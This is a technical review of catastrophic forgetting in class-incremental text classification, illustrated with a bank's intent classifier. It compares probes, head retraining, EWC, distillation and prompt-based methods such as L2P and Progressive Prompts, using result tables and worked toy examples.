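The main comparison used ten backbones. Four were encoders, which read text without generating it (BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes), and six were generative models from the Pythia and Qwen families with up to about 600 million weights. The five benchmark groups were CLINC, split into 15 tasks; Banking, split into seven; a mixture of three topic datasets, including a version of DBpedia, split into five; and two relation datasets, FewRel and TACRED, split into eight each. Most experiments used three random seeds.

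For plain fine-tuning on the generative models, backward transfer averaged −86.7 points at the trained head. With the probe, it stayed close to zero for most models and methods. The separability measure was in between, much nearer to the probe. The table shows some figures for plain fine-tuning from another set of runs. Its last column uses another measure, which needs no trained classifier and assigns each text to the class whose average feature vector is nearest.

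| Backward transfer (points) | Trained head | Grouping without labels | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Banking | −82.35 | −3.71 | −2.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CLINC | −55.36 | −5.63 | −1.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FewRel | −68.38 | 0.41 | −2.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TACRED | −72.07 | −14.57 | −5.99 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Banking | −84.89 | −0.95 | −1.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, CLINC | −57.48 | −4.40 | −2.86 |
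| Qwen3-0.6B, TACRED | −85.17 | −9.35 | −15.91 |

Zheng and colleagues went too far in attributing all the forgetting to the classifier, because the features also deteriorated. On CLINC, learning a task raised Qwen3-0.6B's nearest-class-mean accuracy on that task by 5.3 points on average, and later tasks lowered it by 2.9. On TACRED, accuracy rose by 11.2 points and then fell by 15.9, so later tasks also damaged features that the model had before learning the task.

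The separability measure depends on the grouping algorithm, the scaling of the features and the number of groups, so Kim and colleagues tried five algorithms and several measures that involve no grouping. They also point out that a grouping score is not a classification accuracy, since the matching step uses the true labels of the test texts. Still, when RoBERTa-base was trained with a method that stores one old example per class, it reached 66.69% on CLINC through its head, while grouping the same model's features put 80.02% of the texts in the right group. On the topic datasets the head did better, with 73.23% against 61.80% for the grouping.

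Part of the collapse at the output layer comes from competition between tasks. When Kim and colleagues gave the encoder models a task label for each text, the output layer's backward transfer rose to nearly zero. The separability measure still varied widely between models and methods, which shows that the output layer can look stable while the features beneath it change.

### Retraining only the head

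Kim and colleagues then ran an intervention they call Just LM-Head Tuning. After training the model on the whole task sequence, they froze the backbone and retrained only the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. If accuracy recovers, the backbone must still provide the information the output layer needs.

The researchers train the head separately for each task. Before testing on January's intents, for example, they train it for up to three passes over January's training texts, with the first token of the correct label as the target. The model then generates a label for each test text, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the true label. The researchers restore the old head before moving to the next task.

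They did this for three generative models, Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on all five benchmark groups. Joint training averaged 96.38% on the same models and data. LAMOL_KD and PCLL in the table also combine synthetic rehearsal with distillation.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | With retrained head (%) | Share of the gap to joint training recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 74.6% |
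| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 96.6% |

The gap to joint training splits into a part that retraining the head recovers and a remainder:

$$A^{\text{joint}} - A^{\text{standard}} = \left(A^{\text{retrained}} - A^{\text{standard}}\right) + \left(A^{\text{joint}} - A^{\text{retrained}}\right) .$$

For plain fine-tuning, the total of 85.31 points splits into 63.66 and a remainder of 21.65. For L2KD, the remainder is only 0.82 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that both methods need work on the output layer, and that plain fine-tuning also needs protection for its backbone.

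*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a similar test on a network whose accuracy on its first task had fallen from 0.548 to zero. A new linear head on the frozen backbone restored accuracy to 0.415, 75.7% of the original. A classifier trained on features from just before the end of the network reached 0.468, so those features still held some of the information that the final features had lost.

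The remainder for plain fine-tuning varied widely between datasets. On TACRED it was within about one point of zero for all three models. It was 17 to 21 points on Banking, 19 to 24 on CLINC and 22 to 25 on the topic datasets. On FewRel it was about 44 points for every model, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a loss of information in the features themselves.

Their other measurements make that hard to accept in full, because they rank the datasets in the opposite order from the head-retraining test. In the separate runs with Llama-3.2-1B, plain fine-tuning barely changed how well the features separated FewRel's relations, as the table of backward transfer shows. That model's largest losses in separation were on TACRED, where retraining the head recovered everything.

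Zheng and colleagues also used Pythia-410M and split CLINC and FewRel into the same tasks, and their probe scores support the same conclusion.

| Pythia-410M after plain fine-tuning (%) | CLINC | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head, Kim and colleagues | 4.67 | 6.17 |
| Head retrained for the tested task, Kim and colleagues | 72.47 | 51.31 |
| Linear probe over all classes, Zheng and colleagues | 91.08 | 77.39 |
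| Joint training, Kim and colleagues | 96.33 | 95.35 |

The probe scored 19 points higher than the retrained head on CLINC and 26 points higher on FewRel, even though it had to choose among all the classes. So a good part of what head retraining failed to recover was still in the features.

The procedure may explain some of the difference. It trains the head only on the first token of each label, yet one wrong word later in the label makes the answer wrong. Labels that start with the same word also share a training target. These details can't explain all of the difference, because the same procedure brought L2KD's backbone to about 95% on FewRel. Plain fine-tuning evidently did harm the backbone there, but part of the harm may be to its ability to write out an old label rather than to recognise the relation.

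### What the retrained head has been given

Both tests use the old tasks' training data, which a deployed system under the replay-free rule would not have. Zheng and colleagues say this about their probes, and Kim and colleagues describe head retraining as a diagnostic rather than a deployable method.

The results of these tests also depend on how they use the old data. Zheng and colleagues trained their probes on all tasks mixed together and report that accuracy degraded significantly otherwise. So even with good frozen features, a probe that learns one task at a time has the same trouble as the original head, because it still needs some way to compare old classes with new ones.

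Head retraining reveals even more about the task, because the head has just been trained only on January's labels and the test contains only January's messages. The model can still output any label, but the retraining favours the right month so strongly that the model is nearly given the task. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the test supplies much of the task probability and mainly measures the probability of the class within the task. The joint model gets no such help. The recovery of 96% to 99% therefore shows that L2KD and its relatives preserve the distinctions within each task, but not that they can distinguish January's messages from February's.

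Kim and colleagues also tried a variant on Llama-3.2-1B that avoids this problem. After each task they retrain the head once on a small set of examples from all the tasks so far, and then test on everything. Here they train on the full label. For each task they draw as many examples as it has classes, rounded up to a multiple of four, for a total of 64 texts for TACRED, 84 for Banking and 180 for CLINC. DER++ in the table itself stores old examples, together with the model's scores for them.

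| Dataset and method | Final accuracy (%) | With retrained head (%) | Backward transfer | With retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, plain fine-tuning | 26.98 | 50.55 | −82.35 | −26.29 |
| CLINC, plain fine-tuning | 47.56 | 67.49 | −55.36 | −17.98 |
| TACRED, plain fine-tuning | 33.68 | 61.69 | −72.07 | −10.79 |
| TACRED, DER++ | 35.44 | 59.13 | −69.18 | −13.34 |

The average gain of 24 points is large for so few examples, and it is the best evidence that much of the forgetting in practice comes from a misaligned output layer. But the final scores are far below those of joint training, which reached 97.33% on CLINC with the same model in the main experiments.

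The plain fine-tuning baseline for Llama-3.2-1B ended at 5.89% on CLINC in the main experiments but at 47.56% in these runs. Kim and colleagues note that the two sets of runs are separate but do not explain the gap of more than 40 points, and the variant used a single random seed. With a baseline this unstable, the gain from retraining could also vary a lot from run to run.

The variant also breaks the replay-free rule, because it needs real texts from old tasks. It draws a new sample from the full training sets at every step, so those sets must still be available. A bank that had deleted January's messages could reuse only the ones it had saved. The number of examples per class is also an average. In CLINC, a random sample of 12 texts from a task with ten equally common intents misses any given intent about 28% of the time, so about 42 of the 150 intents have no example in the final sample.

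Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest why a few examples only partly repair the output layer. They trained image networks with different numbers of stored old examples and measured the accuracy of the output layer and a probe. Even a small store kept the old classes separable in the features. The output layer needed far more examples, and its accuracy fully matched the probe's only when the store held nearly all the old data.

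Their explanation is that prolonged training squeezes the stored examples of a class almost into a single point, while unseen examples of the same class remain spread out around it. Many boundaries separate the few stored points perfectly, and nothing in the training determines which one results. Most of them cut through the wider spread of the real class. In a test with a classical classifier that needs only each class's average and spread, replacing the true values with estimates from the stored examples lowered accuracy. When both were estimated this way, the classifier did worse than the network's own output. It did well with the true values, so a method that records them while all of a class's examples are available could avoid the problem.

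### Features that sequential training never forms

Old knowledge can be erased or become unreadable only if the model once had it. Lesort and colleagues' network sorted its cats and dogs by colour alone, so it never learned what distinguishes the two animals. No new output head can tell a cat from a dog using that network's features, and protecting those features would not help.

In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this effect separately from forgetting. They saved a copy of the network after every stage of training and gave a linear probe the features of all the copies side by side. This combination could not forget, because it kept every earlier version of the network. They compared it with a network trained at each stage on all the data so far.

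In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, then to tell digits up to four from larger ones on noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even on noisy images. The saved copies of the network together contained a feature for odd and even and a way of handling noise, and a probe over them beat plain sequential training. But the probe did not match a network trained on both kinds of data together, because the copies had learned to handle noise only for sorting digits by size.

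The gap also appeared without new classes. Hess and colleagues randomly split image datasets into four parts with the same mix of classes and trained on them one after another. Training on all the data so far still consistently beat the saved copies, both with and without labels. Several copies side by side are not the same as one ideal network that forgets nothing, but a further check showed that this difference played a minor role.

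It is less clear how much this matters for pretrained text models, because Hess and colleagues worked only with images. On CLINC, the untouched features of Pythia-410M already supported 91% accuracy, so missing features can have had little effect there. On FewRel, the probe after plain fine-tuning scored 18 points below joint training. Forgetting and the limits of a linear classifier may each explain part of that gap, but one would also expect the model to have missed features that distinguish relations it never saw in the same task.

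## How far do penalties on weight changes and distillation from the old model help?

The bank can try to limit the damage from February's training without redesigning the assistant, by adding a loss term that discourages changes to the weights (a weight penalty) or to the outputs (distillation). Both methods need the January model but none of January's messages, so they satisfy the replay-free rule.

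### A penalty on the weights that matter

The best-known weight penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It treats training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. If January's data $D_A$ and February's data $D_B$ are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

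The first term on the right is February's loss with the sign reversed. The second contains everything January's data imply about the weights, so if it were known exactly, January's messages could be discarded and training would still give the same result as joint training. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so EWC approximates it.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, set out the approximation step by step. At the trained weights $\theta^*$ the January loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero, and for small moves the loss rises like a bowl whose steepness depends on the second derivatives. For the 139.5 million weights of BART-base, a full table of second derivatives would have about $2 \times 10^{16}$ entries. EWC keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights interact. That number is the Fisher information,

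$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_c(x_n)\left(\frac{\partial \log p_c(x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

For each of the $N$ January texts and each label $c$, this takes the rate at which the label's log-probability changes with weight $i$, squares it, and averages the squares according to how probable the labels are. A large value means that a small change in the weight alters the predictions. February's training then minimises

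$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2 .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its January value, with $F_i$ as the stiffness. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Taken literally, the derivation sets $\lambda$ to the ratio of old to new examples, which is 1 for two months of equal size. In practice researchers tune it, and Lesort and colleagues settled on 1,000 for tasks of ten image classes each. The Bayesian argument therefore seems to justify the form of the penalty better than its strength.

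### One weight held, one free

Suppose an assistant has two weights and two intents from January, *card lost* and *failed top-up*. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives *card lost* the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and *failed top-up* the rest. The feature $x_1$ is 1 for lost-card messages and −1 for top-up messages. The feature $x_2$ responds to words about transfers, which customers rarely use in January, so its value that month is always 0.1 or −0.1.

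After training on January's messages, the weights are 2 and 0. The model gives the right label a probability of 0.88 on every message, so this model's Fisher value for weight $i$ is 0.88 × 0.12 × $x_i^2$, which is 0.105 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and February's loss is $0.005\,(w_1^2 + (w_2-2)^2)$, which is lowest at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$. The table shows the weights after training and the score they give a lost-card message whose features are 1 and 0.1. For comparison, one row uses a penalty with the same total stiffness spread equally over both weights.

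| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Lost-card score | February loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After January | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.040 |
| February, no penalty | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| February, equal penalty | 1.68 | 0.32 | 1.71 | 0.028 |
| February, EWC | 1.83 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 0.017 |

EWC keeps the first weight fixed and lets the second change almost freely, so the model keeps its January score and learns more of February's task than it does with the equal penalty.

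Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, where each task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second, whereas EWC let it learn both. In a 2025 replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues report that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. Every task in both studies used the same ten labels, so the network never had to add a class.

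### The old model as a teacher

A distillation method from Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, leaves the weights free and constrains the outputs. Before February's training, the bank would run each February text through the January model, the teacher, and record its probabilities for January's intents. It would then add rows for the new intents, train only those rows for a while, and finally train the whole model, the student, on a combined loss:

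$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{old}} q_i \log \hat q_i .$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy on February's labels. $L_{\text{old}}$ is lowest when the student's probabilities for the old classes, $\hat q_i$, match the teacher's, $q_i$.

Distillation softens both sets of probabilities by dividing every score by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. With scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=1$, and 0.73 and 0.27 at $T=2$. The higher temperature gives more weight to the small probabilities, which show which wrong classes the model treats as similar to the right one. Li and Hoiem used $T=2$ and found that other ways of comparing outputs worked about as well.

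In a test on images with a separate output layer for each task, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene then learned 200 bird species. Its accuracy on scenes afterwards was 43.3% with plain fine-tuning, 47.9% with distillation, and 50.2% with joint training on both tasks. Accuracy was 51.7% when the old network stayed frozen.

### What the teacher's probabilities leave out

The January model from the earlier example gives the February message "I sent money from my card and it never arrived" a probability of 0.88 for *card lost* and 0.12 for *failed top-up*. Neither label is right, but training the new model to match these probabilities keeps the gap between the two scores the same on messages like this one. Some of that stability carries over to real lost-card messages with similar wording.

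Distillation preserves more of what the old model learned when the new texts resemble the old ones. Li and Hoiem tested an extreme case by teaching handwritten digits to a network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy on the objects was 49.8% with distillation, 47.0% with plain fine-tuning and 57.0% with joint training. The old network's outputs on digits carried little information about photographs. Banking requests resemble each other much more than digits resemble photographs, so the old model's probabilities should be more informative there.

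However, the January model has no row for *transfer delayed*, so matching its probabilities can't train the new model to score that intent correctly on a lost-card message.

The loss $L_{\text{old}}$ also does not stop the old classes' scores from all falling together, because a softmax over January's intents depends only on the differences between their scores. If February's training lowers the scores from 2 and 0 to −3 and −5, the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12 and $L_{\text{old}}$ does not change, but any new intent that scores above −3 now ranks above both. Cross-entropy on the new classes pushes the old scores down in this way.

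Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Continual Learning for Text Classification with Lightweight Snapshots*, found that accuracy depends on how the student's outputs are matched to the teachers'. They trained a multilingual BERT on 12 topics of Chinese news, in four tasks of three. Their method keeps a small teacher, 0.8% the size of BERT, for each earlier task. Final accuracy was 38.3% without distillation and 76.5% when the student matched the teachers' probabilities within each task. It rose to 83.7% when the student matched the raw scores, which fixes their level as well as their differences, and to 86.3% when it matched the exponentials of the scores, which gives large scores more influence.

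This stricter matching can reduce accuracy on the newest task. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and found that at $T=1$ the final model scored 75.9% on old tasks but only 8.5% on the newest one. At $T=3$ it scored about 86% on both.

### A teacher for the new task

*Lifelong Language Knowledge Distillation* (Chuang, Su and Chen, 2020) proposes L2KD, which uses a teacher to help the model learn each new task. It trains a fresh copy of the language model on that task alone, and the main model then learns to match this copy's probabilities for each next word. The idea is that the main model will lose less old knowledge if it learns the new task more efficiently. L2KD discards the teacher after the task, so it has no teacher for earlier tasks and rehearses them with LAMOL's synthetic texts.

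Chuang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on five text classification datasets in sequence. When the hardest dataset came first, average accuracy was 75.5% with LAMOL alone, 77.1% with L2KD added, and 77.2% with joint training. In the reverse order, adding L2KD raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.1%. Most of the gain came from texts that the new-task teachers classified correctly.

Their five tasks were whole datasets, and they used LAMOL in its original task-incremental form, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the methods choose among all the classes. In Zheng and colleagues' class-incremental test on CLINC, L2KD scored well below a LAMOL variant, although retraining its head for each task recovers most of the loss.

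### Comparative tests on text

Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, tested EWC on five pretrained models and three datasets, each split into tasks of ten classes. In the class-incremental setting, EWC beat plain fine-tuning in only 5 of the 15 combinations, by less than three points each time. On CLINC, joint training scored about 95% with every model, while plain fine-tuning and EWC never exceeded 16%.

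The experiments in *Class Incremental Learning for Intent Classification with Limited or No Old Data* (Paul, Sorokin and Gaspers, 2022) come closest to the bank's situation. The researchers trained BERT-large on 50 CLINC intents and then added 20 at a time until it had all 150, keeping only the previous model. As the number of classes grew, they raised the weight on distillation relative to the new labels from 0.71 in the first update to 0.87 in the last. The results are averages over five runs.

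The table also includes a second sequence by Wang and colleagues, which mixes Chinese news with four English datasets.

| Final accuracy (%) | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Distillation from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CLINC, BERT | 15.1 | 12.1 | not tested |
| Paul and colleagues, CLINC, BERT-large | 29.1 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Chinese news | 27.4 | 51.8 | 43.8 |
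| Wang and colleagues, mixed datasets | 19.6 | 60.4 | 21.5 |

On CLINC, Banking, DBpedia and HWU, Momeni and Liu report that the weight penalty beat plain fine-tuning slightly and distillation fell below it.

The ranking of the two methods changes from test to test. EWC did best in the two sequences with few tasks. On the mixed datasets it was within half a point of joint training after the second task (94.7% against 95.2%), but it dropped to 50.4% after the third. Other importance measures gave equally unstable results. R-Walk, which also accounts for how training moved each weight, scored 73.5% on the Chinese news and 23.1% on the mixed datasets.

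Paul and colleagues' distillation result needs some caution because their models were poorly trained. Even plain fine-tuning, which normally learns the newest classes almost perfectly, reached only 40% on the last 20 intents. Distillation also did not protect the oldest intents. All three methods ended between 57% and 59% on the first 50 intents, calculated by subtracting the reported forgetting from the starting accuracy. Distillation's advantage came from the four groups in between, where it averaged 39%, against 20% for EWC and 11% for plain fine-tuning.

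Paul and colleagues also tested RecAdam, the optimiser from Chen and Hou's group. It replaces the Fisher values with the same penalty strength for every weight, and gradually removes the penalty during training to focus the model on the new task. That suits its original purpose, adapting a pretrained model to a single task. On CLINC, the model reached at least 93% accuracy on each new group of intents but forgot all the earlier groups. Its final accuracy was 13.1%, about what a model that could classify only the last 20 of the 150 intents would score.

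### The missing comparison

Neither method adds a comparison between old texts and new classes. In the two-weight example, EWC kept the lost-card score at 2.01. A new row for *transfer delayed* has no January value to return to and no Fisher value, so EWC doesn't stop it from scoring 2.5 on the same message. In principle, the Bayesian approach would prevent this if the head had contained every row from the start, because January's texts would have provided evidence that the other rows should score low on them. EWC lacks that evidence when engineers add the rows later.

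Lesort and colleagues support the argument with an experiment in which a network learned 30 image classes from three datasets, one dataset at a time. The weight penalties clearly beat plain fine-tuning when the network was told which dataset an image came from, but were almost no better when it was not. Storing 100 real examples per class worked well in both cases. Lesort and colleagues had tuned the penalties for the first case, so a different strength might have helped somewhat in the second.

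The best evidence on text comes from Wang and colleagues. In one version of their method, the model scored 98.5% when told which task each text came from and 75.8% when not told. It had forgotten almost nothing within tasks, so nearly all the errors came from confusing one task with another. They then gave all rows of the classification head the same length and penalised overlap between new rows and old ones, which raised the score without task labels to 86.3%. This needs no old texts, because the old rows are still in the head.

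Paul and colleagues repeated their test with five unlabelled texts for each old intent, using the previous model to label them. Final accuracy rose from 29.1% to 73.1% for plain fine-tuning, from 29.6% to 74.7% for EWC and from 43.8% to 75.5% for distillation. A few old texts helped far more than either EWC or distillation did, but using them breaks the replay-free rule. Rehearsal also counteracts changes to the weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of never comparing old and new intents from ordinary forgetting.

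The missing comparison can't fully explain EWC's failures on text. Wu and colleagues also ran their test with the task identity given, where the penalty should help most, and again EWC beat plain fine-tuning in only 5 of 15 combinations. On CLINC with BERT, it scored 41.7%, compared with 51.2% without the penalty.

### Importance measured at a single point

The Fisher values describe the loss only near the January weights, and they can be badly wrong further away. Suppose January's training had continued until the first weight in the example was 6 instead of 2. The model would be almost certain of its answers, so small changes in the weight would barely affect them, and the Fisher value would fall from 0.105 to 0.0025. February's training would then pull the weight from 6 down to 1.19, below the 1.83 it reaches when it starts from 2. The penalty estimates that this move raises January's loss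 by about 0.03, but the actual rise is about 0.26.

That is a calculation on a toy model, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem in real networks. They trained networks to play single Atari games and then added random noise to the weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values do carry information about importance. But noise restricted to directions that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher values did as much harm as noise concentrated on low-value weights, when it should have done none. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

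### Penalties that accumulate

After February, the bank has two sets of old weights to protect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest either a separate penalty for each task or one combined penalty. Huszár argues in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that separate penalties give the earliest tasks too much influence.

In the example, February's training ended with the first weight at 1.83, a compromise that already includes January's pull toward 2. A second penalty anchored at 2 therefore counts January twice. February's loss has a curvature of 0.01, so its spring is about a tenth as stiff as January's. Together, the two springs pull the weight toward 1.99, almost undoing February's change. Huszár recommends a single penalty anchored at the latest weights, with the stiffness from both tasks added.

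This argument rests on the derivation, not on an experiment. In the title of their 2018 reply, Kirkpatrick and colleagues called the penalty "empirically valid" (cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, 2022). A variant in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) multiplies the old Fisher values by a factor $\gamma$ before adding the new ones, so a factor below 1 gradually weakens the penalty for early tasks.

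Even a single penalty, tied to the previous model's weights, may leave too little freedom to learn new classes. When Paul and colleagues used EWC this way, it reached only 15.7% and 23.0% on the last two newly learned groups of intents, while plain fine-tuning reached 51.8% and 40.0%. But in the third update EWC did better than plain fine-tuning on the new group, 70.2% against 51.0%, so the penalty does not restrict learning more with every task.

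## Do learned prompts on a frozen model avoid forgetting?

The bank could freeze the backbone completely instead of penalizing changes to it. February's training then can't damage anything stored in those weights. Prompt methods train only a small set of extra input vectors and the head on the new intents. Both keep changing from month to month, so the assistant can still forget earlier intents.

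### Soft prompts

The first layer of a language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors in front of these. They need not match any real words, because gradient descent sets their values directly while the backbone stays fixed. For a text $x$ with label $y$ and a prompt $P$, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, write the objective as

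$$\max_{P} \sum_{x,y} \log p_{\theta,P}\big(y \mid [P; x]\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights and $[P; x]$ is the prompt followed by the text. Later layers mix information from all positions, so the prompt changes the features of the message even though no weight in the backbone moves. For BART-base, a prompt of 20 vectors has 15,360 numbers, about 0.01% of the model.

If the bank trained a separate prompt for each month, the assistant would need a message's month to pick the prompt. If it trained a single prompt month after month, February's training would overwrite what the prompt learned in January.

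### How L2P selects a prompt

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed L2P to avoid both problems. The method was developed for images, but the procedure is the same for text. L2P keeps a pool of $M$ prompts and selects $N$ of them for each input. Each prompt $P_i$ has a key $k_i$, a trainable vector of the same length as the model's feature vector.

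To classify a message, L2P first runs it through the frozen model without any prompt. The resulting features are the query $q(x)$. A message always has the same query, because the model never changes. L2P then computes the cosine distance $\gamma$ between the query and each key, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and selects the $N$ prompts with the closest keys. It puts them in front of the message's own vectors $x_e$,

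$$x_p = [P_{s_1}; \dots; P_{s_N}; x_e],$$

and runs the result through the frozen model a second time. Finally it averages the output vectors at the prompt positions, and the head turns this average, $\bar h(x_p)$, into class scores.

Training adjusts the selected prompts, their keys and the head to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(g(\bar h(x_p)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma\big(q(x), k_{s_i}\big),$$

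where $g$ is the head. The cross-entropy term trains the head and the selected prompts. The other term pulls the selected keys toward the query, so that similar messages select the same prompts in future. The keys receive no gradient from the classification loss, as *CODA-Prompt* (2022) points out. They therefore group messages by similarity, whether or not that grouping helps to classify them.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 image classes, Wang and colleagues used ten prompts of five vectors each, selected five prompts per image and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The prompts have 38,400 parameters and the keys have 7,680, which together add 0.05% to the model's parameter count.

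When training tasks are clearly separated, L2P can also multiply each distance by how often earlier tasks selected that prompt, which steers a new task toward prompts that earlier tasks rarely used. This adjustment does not apply at test time.

### One message, three ways to fail

Suppose the bank's pool has two prompts, A and B, and L2P selects one per message. For simplicity, every query is a direction in a plane. In January, messages about lost cards lie at 0° and an equal number about failed top-ups lie at 40°. L2P selects A for all of them, and training moves A's key to 20°, midway between the two groups. In February, the adjustment makes L2P select B for every message. Messages about delayed transfers lie at −10° and those about cancelled transfers lie at −20°, so B's key ends up at −15°.

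In March a customer writes "Could you help me find my lost card?" The query is at 0°, as it would have been in January. Its cosine distance is 0.060 from A's key and 0.034 from B's, so L2P selects B, which it has trained only on messages about transfers. January's rows in the head were trained on features produced with A but now receive features produced with B. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives this kind of interference between tasks as a reason to abandon keys. Training the prompts better would not correct the choice, because the query comes from the frozen model alone. The keys can't separate January's messages from February's if the frozen model's features don't.

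Without the adjustment, February's messages might also select A. Training would then adapt A to transfers, with no January messages to limit the change. In March, L2P would still select A for the lost-card message, but A would have changed, and so would the message's features. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the adjustment on a sequence of five very different image datasets. Average accuracy was 81.14% with the full method, 62.26% without the adjustment and 51.96% with a single shared prompt.

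Even if L2P selects A and A has not changed, the head can still misclassify the message. Its rows keep training on new classes, with the same bias toward recent classes as in plain fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also tested this by freezing the backbone and training only a head on one task after another.

| Average accuracy (%), no stored examples | CIFAR-100 | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, head trained in sequence | 17.72 | 39.49 |
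| Plain fine-tuning of all weights | 33.61 | 20.12 |
| EWC | 47.01 | 50.93 |
| Distillation from the previous model | 60.69 | 47.91 |
| L2P | 83.83 | 81.14 |
| Joint training | 90.85 | 93.93 |

Freezing the backbone was worse than not protecting the model at all on CIFAR-100, but Zheng and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on CLINC.

L2P's large lead over the frozen baseline may come partly from its training loss rather than its prompts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) report in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* that prompt methods commonly compute the loss over only the current task's classes. Training on February's intents would then leave January's rows in the head unchanged, and Zheng and colleagues found that freezing old rows helped greatly on CLINC. However, this loss would not train the model to compare old intents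 with new ones.

### Progressive Prompts needs the task

Razdaibiedina and colleagues avoid overwriting by adding a new prompt for every task and freezing the old ones. For task $k$, the method trains only the new prompt $P_k$, using the input $[P_k, \dots, P_1, x]$, where $x$ is the text. Each new prompt can therefore build on the earlier ones without changing them. The input grows with each task. With the 20 vectors per task they used for BERT, a text from the fifteenth task would have 300 prompt vectors in front of it.

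This prevents forgetting only if the assistant selects the right prompts for each message. A January message needs $P_1$ alone, and a February message needs $P_2$ followed by $P_1$. The paper assumes that the model "has access to the task identity in both training and inference". The BERT version also trains a separate head for each task. The published results are therefore task-incremental and do not carry over to class-incremental learning.

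Progressive Prompts did well on the easier problem, in which the model doesn't have to work out which dataset a text came from. In the BERT experiments, the model learned five text classification datasets in sequence and reached an average accuracy of 77.9%, against 76.3% for the best method with stored examples and 18.4% for plain fine-tuning. Separate copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on one dataset and so with nothing to forget, averaged 73.9%. With the language model T5 and only a few training examples, Progressive Prompts scored 75.1% and the separate copies 70.0%. The earlier prompts evidently helped the model learn later tasks.

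In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested learned prompts without the task identity by putting all the stored prompts in front of every text. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped substantially. For two sentence pairs whose correct label was "entailment", the model with Progressive Prompts answered "True" and "4.0". The first is a label from another task, and the second is not a label in any of the tasks.

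Tiwari and colleagues' method, GRID, merges prompts that seem redundant so that the pool stops growing. To prevent invalid answers, it infers the type of task from the text and a set of candidate labels, then restricts the model's output to tokens from those labels. This works for a mixture of tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, because they have different kinds of labels. It would help the bank much less, because a candidate set containing only January's intents would already reveal the month, and a set containing every intent would leave the model with the original problem. They say that their setting differs from class-incremental learning, in which all classes share one label space.

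### Prompt tuning and LoRA at the output

The most direct evidence on class-incremental learning with text comes from Kim and colleagues, who also ran the head-retraining test. They applied prompt tuning and LoRA to Llama-3.2-1B on Banking, CLINC and the relation dataset TACRED.

LoRA also freezes the original weights, but it adds a trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ is 768 × 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With $A$ of size 768 × 8 and $B$ of size 8 × 768, the correction has 12,288.

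The table gives accuracy and backward transfer measured at the model's output. The gain is the average change in accuracy on a task from just before learning it to just after. The last column shows the score a model would get if it classified the final task perfectly and got everything else wrong.

| | Last accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Gain from learning a task | Final task only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
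| Prompt tuning, Banking | 5.23 | −18.64 | 17.65 | 14.3 |
| Prompt tuning, CLINC | 10.20 | −49.12 | 48.31 | 6.7 |
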